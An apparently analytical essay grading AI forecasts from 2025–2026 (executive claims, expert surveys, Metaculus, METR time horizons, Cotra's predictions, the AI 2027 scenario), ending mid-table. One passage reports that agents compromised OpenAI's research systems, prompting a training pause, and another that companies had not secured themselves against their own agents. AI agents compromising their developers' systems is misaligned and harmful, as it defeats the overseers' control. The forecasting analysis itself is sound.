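Karpathy's definition of an agent was demanding. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that Karpathy had in mind something "like an employee or an intern that you would hire". A day earlier, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents using a looser definition, so the two could have disagreed about the slogan even if they agreed on every fact about the year's products.

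By January 2026 Karpathy was writing most of his code by giving instructions in English. According to The Decoder, he thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. Its headline described this as a reversal from calling agents useless, although he had been using Claude and Codex when he criticised them.

On the strict reading, an agent must be able to replace an employee, and Karpathy's forecast of about a decade is open until 2035. His opinion of coding agents in 2026 doesn't contradict it, because an employee also has to remember last month's work and handle unfamiliar problems. If the forecast covers coding agents, it proved wrong after about two months. That is an error of nearly ten years, larger than that of any optimist in this batch whose deadline has passed. Karpathy correctly described the agents he was using but misjudged how long their faults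 in programming would last.

### The verdicts

In the table, forecasts that contain "may" are graded as if they said "will", except where the reading is "as written".

| Claim | Date | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | As written | Unscorable |
| | | Measurable at many companies | Premature |
| | | Coding agents change some companies | Met |
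| Weil: ChatGPT does things in the real world | End of 2025 | It can act on the web | Met |
| | | People can rely on it for forms and bookings | Premature |
| Huang: the age of agents is here | None | As written | Unscorable |
| Benioff: one billion agents | End of 2025 | Any plausible count | Premature |
| Zuckerberg: an agent with a mid-level engineer's abilities is possible | End of 2025 | Coding tasks of a few hours | Met |
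| | | The whole job | Premature |
| Zuckerberg: such agents are not yet widely deployed | End of 2025 | As written | Met |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for work on Llama | October 2026 | That work only | Probably met |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | The whole industry | Premature |
| | | Anthropic | Probably met |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | The whole industry | Premature |
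| | | Anthropic | Met |
| Amodei: models can do anything a person can on a computer (70–80%) | March 2029 | Latest date in the range | Open |
| Krishna: AI writes 20–30% of code | None | As written | Unscorable |
| Clinton: virtual employees begin work | April 2026 | Own login and a narrow role | Met |
| | | The full description | Premature |
| Deloitte: 25% of companies using generative AI pilot agents | 2025 | Experiments count | Met |
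| Deloitte: 50% do so | 2027 | Large companies | Overtaken |
| | | All companies using generative AI | Open |
| Gartner: 40% of business applications include agents | End of 2026 | As written | Open |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | As written | Open |
| Gartner: 33% of business applications include agentic AI | 2028 | As written | Open |
| Gartner: agents make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 | As written | Unscorable |
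| Newport: none of the predictions for 2025 came true | End of 2025 | Office work other than programming | Largely correct |
| | | All work | Wrong |
| Marcus: agents are hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | As written | Met |
| Marcus: language models never deliver the promised agents | None | Programming | Wrong |
| | | All-purpose digital employees | Open |
| Karpathy: agents need about a decade | About 2035 | Agents that can replace an employee | Open |
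| | | Coding agents | Overtaken |

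## Scoring expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Executives choose their own words, so a grader has to guess what they meant by "may" or "the workforce". Surveys and forecasting platforms ask many people the same written question and request a numerical answer, which removes much of this guesswork, although question writers also make mistakes.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, most of whom came through X and the site's newsletter. They were not typical of AI researchers, let alone of the public. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of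 an extremely bad outcome from this, such as human extinction, above 10%.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Figure at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 3% too low |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 9% too high |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 24% too low |
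| OSWorld: simple computer jobs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 17% too low |
| FrontierMath: hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 2% too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | More than three times too high |

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven engineering problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a strong solution by an expert. When METR gave skilled engineers eight hours, the median score was 0.66 and the top tenth reached 1.22, so the forecasters correctly predicted that AI would perform close to the level of a very good engineer. The outcome is slightly uncertain because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. A stronger model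 might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents reasoned that companies tuned their models for this test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass 50%. In Epoch AI's own runs, the models had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved all of those. To score 88%, one model would have had to solve more problems than all the models combined.

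Respondents made their largest error on any test on Cybench. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Binksmith and colleagues had also told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which, added to 45%, would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

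The revenue question had a similar fault. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8 times. Some people may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did so.

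The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than its 2% error suggests. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards, and the 2% error comes from pooling the two groups.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* draws the "naive" conclusion that AI is roughly on track to reach human level in 2030, the respondents' median date. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast test scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Those who expected it sooner had tended to forecast higher scores. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's date, even if people who are right about tests are also more likely to be right about human-level AI.

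AI Digest's new survey for 2026 closed in January and cannot be fully scored until the year ends. One of its questions is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In March, traders on a matching question at the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is in that range, but it is based on a new set of tasks, which the question's rules may not allow.

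### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The group behind the 2016 survey repeated it in 2022 and, on a much larger scale, in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those invited. Each respondent answered questions on four of 39 tasks, giving three pairs of a year and a probability for each task. For each task, the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

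The 2016 definition of "feasible" still applied. Several of the new tasks describe an agent's work, because the system gets a short instruction and no further human help.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website from a specification, including secure payments | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it to score better on a chosen test | 2028 or earlier | Met |
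| Replicate a paper from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Open |
| Research and write such a paper | 2042 | Open |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | Overtaken |

The evidence on the payment site is indirect but strong. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer. Either would take a person weeks or months, and an ordinary payment site is a much smaller job. On fine-tuning, agents were scoring above the expert solution on RE-Bench, on average, by the end of 2025.

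Grace and colleagues show the forecast dates for these two milestones only as points on a chart, so it is unclear whether events overtook the forecasts. If the date was 2028, the events came well over a year early, but if it was 2026, the researchers were about right. The forecast for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics was clearly too late, since OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 arrived more than 20 years before the forecast date. However, solving a problem from a single prompt requires less independent action than building and running a website.

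Both coding tasks were new in 2023, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare them with. The forecast dates for the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022 moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Over the same period, the forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

The date for general AI moves so easily partly because it depends on how the question is asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also extrapolated from respondents' estimates of how far their own fields had come, which gave 19 years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task gave 93 years. A grader who picks one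 of these numbers should explain why it represents what the respondents believed.

Some respondents seem not to have known what AI could already do. A reader's comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* points out that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had already achieved. Researchers can publish in one branch of AI without following the others, so they can forecast a milestone too late simply because their knowledge of current AI is out of date. The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely but had a similar problem on Cybench.

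### What Metaculus asked about general AI

Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities and dates and can revise them whenever they like. Its best-known AI question asks when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. To count, a single system must do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it
- score highly on a broad set of exam questions
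- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions

The median moved from roughly the 2050s at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s in 2023, a much larger shift than in the survey of researchers. It won't be clear which forecast was better until somebody announces a qualifying system.

These criteria are a poor test of agents. The exam and the programming problems need no long sequence of actions, and the Turing test lasts only two hours. Only the model car requires the system to carry out a plan in the physical world, and that also takes good robotics. The question could therefore stay open because no robot was dexterous enough, even if AI could do most office work unattended. A companion question on "weakly general" AI drops the robot and includes an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires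 exploration but has little to do with paid work.

Narrower questions can be scored much sooner. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, according to Open Philanthropy (2023).

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public. Its definition of AGI fits office agents better than Metaculus's does because it leaves out physical work. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

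In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. This implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%, and the overall probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The forecast is still open.

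The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are easier to check. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast for December and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

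The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, with a median date of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Reaching eight hours from Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes takes 1.4 doublings, which is about six months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and ten months if it doubles every seven. Even the slower trend would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date would be right only if progress slowed sharply or the Mythos result was much too high.

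The panel had been too cautious about coding before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 on a hard coding test, but a model has already scored 33%.

Another of the panel's figures can't be scored as a probability. Panellists estimated that 23% of the panel would later choose a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the best match for events. Early reports described this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and the institute corrected its account, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist could be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario and also be certain that it would not happen.

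### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, although she was too optimistic about every test except FrontierMath and her revenue forecast was far too low. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She reviewed all ten forecasts in another post on 13 August, with two AI models, Fable and Sol, doing much of the checking.

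| Task | Forecast | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but close |
| Make a simple two-hour story game from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
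| Match a top player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not done |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | 20% | Not done |
| Write a paper fit for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science | 20% | Ambiguous |

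With only two probabilities, the Brier score is easy to work out. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if AI does the task and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a 20% forecast scores the reverse. Call an outcome a surprise if it goes against the more likely side. With *k* surprises among the ten forecasts, the average score is

*B* = 0.04 + 0.06*k*

Cotra expected the likelier outcome to occur in about four out of five forecasts in each set, which would mean two surprises per set and a score of 0.16. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

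Suppose the year had ended on 13 August. The missing video would have been one surprise, and the story game would have counted as done. The total then depends on the party and the paper:

| | Paper counts as done | Paper does not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Party counts as done** | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| **Party does not count** | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Two judgment calls can thus more than double the score, or they can cancel out. The score is 0.16 whether AI can do both tasks or neither, although progress was faster in the first case. A Brier score measures the size of the errors but not their direction, so checking whether a forecaster was too optimistic requires looking at the individual tasks.

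The outcome of the party forecast is unclear because the forecast is about what agents can do, and most of the available evidence is about what people use them for. AI agents can send invitations, keep a guest list and order a cake, but nobody seems to have documented an agent doing the whole job. Fable thought an agent had probably done it without publicity, while Sol thought none had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but thought an agent might manage with more elaborate software and more money than a parent would spend. A grader could settle the question by giving several agents a budget and a guest list and asking them to plan a party.

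The doubt about the paper is whether AI could write it. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. She judged that AI had met the forecast "in spirit", since she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. OpenAI's manuscripts in October strengthened the case that it had. Someone who requires a paper that a top journal would accept without human rewriting could still count the forecast as unmet.

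The other verdicts could change too. If an agent makes the four-minute video before 31 December, every score in the table falls by 0.06. A strict grader might reject the story games already on sale, which probably took more human guidance than a one-paragraph prompt, and that would add 0.06. Depending on how all four doubtful cases are resolved, the final score could be anywhere from 0.04, which is excellent, to 0.28, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

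The wording of one forecast also changed between the two posts. In January the AI had to match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, but in August it had to match a top player who had practised for 50 hours. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the agents in one project won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher, even with software built for that game.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. She was confident that no agent had organised a wedding unaided, because the commercial incentive was obvious and she would have heard about it. She thought agents were still too unreliable, and their judgment too poor, for a project of that size.

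In January she expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. In November METR put the best models at about 40 hours, a working week, on its new tasks. Her January forecast was too low, and the revised one looks too high with less than a month to go. The FrontierMath forecasters also overcorrected after o3's startling result.

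### Tests compared with real-world use

At first glance, the AI Digest respondents were much better at forecasting test results than other outcomes. Their median forecast was within 25% of the result on all five tests, but it was off by nearly half for revenue and by a factor of more than three for public concern.

Part of this difference arises because a test score cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 62% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.6, while revenue has no such limit. Measuring the error by failure rate instead removes much of this advantage. Respondents expected the best agent to fail at 38% of the Cybench tasks, and it failed at 18%. That is an error by a factor of 2.1, their worst on a test and close to their error of 1.9 on revenue. They still did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

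Most errors about what AI could do were underestimates. Researchers in 2023 predicted dates for mathematics that were decades too late, the expert panel was too low on METR's horizon and on coding, and the AI Digest median was too low on four of five tests. SWE-bench was the main exception. Even forecasters who are more optimistic than most of their profession can evidently be too cautious.

Errors about the economy and public opinion were more mixed. Respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Managers in McKinsey's 2025 survey expected far more job cuts from AI than they later reported.

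None of the scored questions asked how many people or companies would use agents, so the surveys provide little direct evidence on whether forecasters were too optimistic about deployment. The nearest substitutes are Cotra's party and wedding tasks, which involve other people, money and a fixed date. Her January expectations for those two tasks were about right, though she underestimated progress in mathematics.

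## Scoring trend extrapolations and scenarios

Trend extrapolations include the calculation, so anyone can redo it when new data arrive, whereas most survey respondents give a number without explaining how they reached it. Some scenario writers have also graded their own past predictions.

### How a trend becomes a date

To extrapolate the time horizon, a forecaster chooses a starting horizon *H*₀, a target *H* and a doubling time *d*. Dividing the target by the starting horizon gives the growth needed, and the wait is

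*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀)

In the first version of Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR forecast when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month, which it counts as 167 working hours. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about one hour, so the horizon had to double 7.4 times.

| Doubling time | Wait from February 2025 | Date of a 167-hour horizon | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
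|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | June 2029 | 8 hours |
| 4 months | 30 months | August 2027 | 38 hours |

METR estimated in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. That is five times what a seven-month doubling time implied and almost exactly what a four-month doubling time implied. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate comes from a new set of tasks and could be wrong by a factor of two. But even half the estimate would be two and a half times what the seven-month doubling time implied.

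*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* forecasts month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. From 40 hours, the horizon has to double 2.1 more times to reach that length. This would take until about July 2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or until early 2028 at the original seven months. The forecast can't be scored yet, but the early end of its range now looks more likely.

The projected date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon, because an error in the doubling time affects every doubling. It also depends on the required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.7 doublings, which would take until spring 2028 at four months each.

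Growth could also slow down or speed up. The essay *METR Time Horizons* expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of the computing budget and companies could no longer increase that share so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. In January, METR (2026) discussed a reason to expect faster growth instead. An AI that could do everything people do would have no finite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. There is little data on when this would happen or how sharply growth would accelerate.

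METR added that all the tasks in its set are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months involves other people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra suggests that long projects may be easier than their length implies, because teams routinely break them into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the pieces. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

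Many people criticized trend extrapolation in 2025. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's trend to justify expecting very capable AI before 2030. In 2026 its author added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. He later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. Much of the scenario is about propaganda and politics, but it also discusses agents throughout.

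| Year | Claim about agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People imagine assistants that shop online or build a website, but early versions are not very useful | Met |
| 2023 | Assistants seem just around the corner, investors fund many start-ups, and most of the products don't work | Met |
| 2024 | Some of these products start to work | Met |
| 2024 | The hype begins to fade | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Overtaken on a lenient reading |
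| 2025 | Developers use reinforcement learning to train whole systems to act, and let them run longer before answering | Met |
| 2026 | Assistants work for serious economic tasks | Met for programming, doubtful for consumers |
| 2026 | They work thanks to methods developed for playing games | Wrong |

The entry for 2023 closely resembles AutoGPT. AI became good at Diplomacy earlier than forecast. In 2022 Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league, although the games were short and many of the players were not experts. Interest in agents did not fade in 2024, and by the end of that year companies were preparing to announce the "year of agents".

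Kokotajlo expected developers to train agents on ever more games until they became useful assistants. Companies instead got most of the improvement from training on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This was a substantial mistake about the cause of the improvement, but it barely affected the forecast dates.

The record is impressive for a forecast made when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. A forecast of no change would have been wrong about nearly everything in the table. But people still read this scenario because it turned out well, and nobody has collected the 2021 scenarios that didn't. Its accuracy is good evidence that such a forecast was possible, but much weaker evidence that scenarios in general can be trusted.

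### AI 2027 and the agents of 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds agents that take over its programming and then its research. AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Events move faster in the scenario than its authors expected. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, while Lifland's own median date for one was 2030. A grader should therefore keep the scenario's dates separate from the authors' forecasts.

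The scenario's description of mid-2025 has held up well. In it, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito and ask before paying, but few people use them. Coding agents begin to change programmers' work, sometimes saving hours or days. Agents are impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month.

All of this was broadly correct. The AI Futures Project found only small errors: programmers did not give agents many instructions through Slack or Teams, and coding agents were perhaps slightly more reliable than expected. The prediction that OpenBrain would lead its rivals by three to nine months was more clearly wrong, because the leading US companies were at most about two months apart.

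*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, judged in autumn 2025 that events were about one month behind the scenario, but conceded that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. They covered only the next few months, and Operator was already on sale and struggling when they were made. Still, the scenario was more accurate than several executives who had the same information and predicted that agents would run people's errands that year.

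### Why the scenario scored 65% and then 75%

The scenario's numbers are a harder test than its descriptions.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speedup of software research | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |

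The worst miss among the tests was on SWE-bench, where the forecast was a gain of 13 points in a few months and the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress, but by less.

The AI Futures Project calculated a pace for each prediction, grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups. The results were between 58% and 66% of the scenario's speed, which it summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

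The time horizon got two scores because a plotting error made the curve that the authors shared in April 2025 differ from their own model. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, and at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The error misled readers while the forecast was running. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader replied that the published curve reached four hours by the end of the year and called the result strong evidence against the model, which was a reasonable conclusion from the graph. A strict grader should use 0.66, the figure for the published curve, because that was the forecast people saw. The 1.04 figure is the better guide to whether the model's reasoning was sound.

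In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026. They estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed and used 75% as their working figure. Part of the rise may come from the choice of predictions, since they dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 tests, including the incorrect one for SWE-bench. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

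The fuller text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. The leading American companies had not secured themselves against their own agents, let alone reached the security level in the scenario. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

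The scenario forecast that its leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, Fortune reported in November, which is already a rate of $68 billion a year. But the model run closest to the scenario will almost certainly turn out premature in putting the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to get there.

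### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors kept revising their forecasts while readers compared events with the scenario. Their main milestone is now the "automated coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The "superhuman coder" milestone they used in 2025 was similar but somewhat more demanding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
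|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier at every update in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to METR's newer data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

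That second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. No measurement determines the target, so a forecaster can move the date by half a year just by changing their impression of a model. By August the authors considered this weakness serious enough that they preferred another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The method assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially, where *u* is how many times as fast programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was currently 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

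The forecast's weak point is its estimate of the current speedup. Anthropic's employees had reported an average speedup of 4 in a survey, which would move the date to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, taken from METR's experiment with developers, would move it to spring 2030. His central estimate lies between the survey figure, which probably overstates the speedup, and the experimental result, which METR considers biased toward understating it.

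He was struck that the methods based on horizons, speedup and revenue gave nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which better shows how uncertain the date remained.

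### The estimate that put reality five months ahead

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

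The scenario's figure for the end of 2026, a speedup of 1.9, covered only software research, and AI also improves because companies use more computing power. If software accounted for half of all progress, making it 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast, which is less than a speedup of 1.7.

The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

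Both forecasts are still open, and both assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition could make them hard to score. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after agents had compromised its research systems. Two weeks is presumably not substantial, but the forecasters would need to say in advance how long a pause must last to count.

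The November result, which put progress five months ahead of the forecast, is compatible with the 75% score from August because it depends on one measure, while the August score averaged many. Progress on that one measure was far behind the forecast in both earlier gradings, so either AI's contribution to research grew extremely fast in 2026 or at least one of the estimates was poor.

METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounted for the same share of the speedup across that range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and at the low end actual progress would probably be behind the scenario again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

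The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and it may have adopted the same kind of training later than OpenAI did.

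Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment strongly favours an earlier date for AI that can automate AI research. He is less convinced that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

### Naam's evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, criticised the idea of runaway self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Then, on 21 November, he argued that the time-horizon graphs badly exaggerate what agents can do in real work, and that data from OpenAI and Google now prove it.

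He used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizon that the models in use at each company would have on METR's test. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

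His most dramatic comparison sets the same data against an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. This gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction. If the horizon doubled every four months from the 3 hours 6 minutes METR measured in May, it would be only about six hours in September, and the ratio for OpenAI would be about 31. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare the same models.

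The companies' own publications support the general point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents' success rates rose between January and July, but that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Naam's source for OpenAI is the 18 November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

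Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

The 46% figure suggests that agents at OpenAI have a 50% horizon of slightly under three hours, compared with METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The gap would then be about 14-fold, which is large but less than half of Naam's figure for the 80% horizon.

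Several differences between the two measures could produce such a gap:

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
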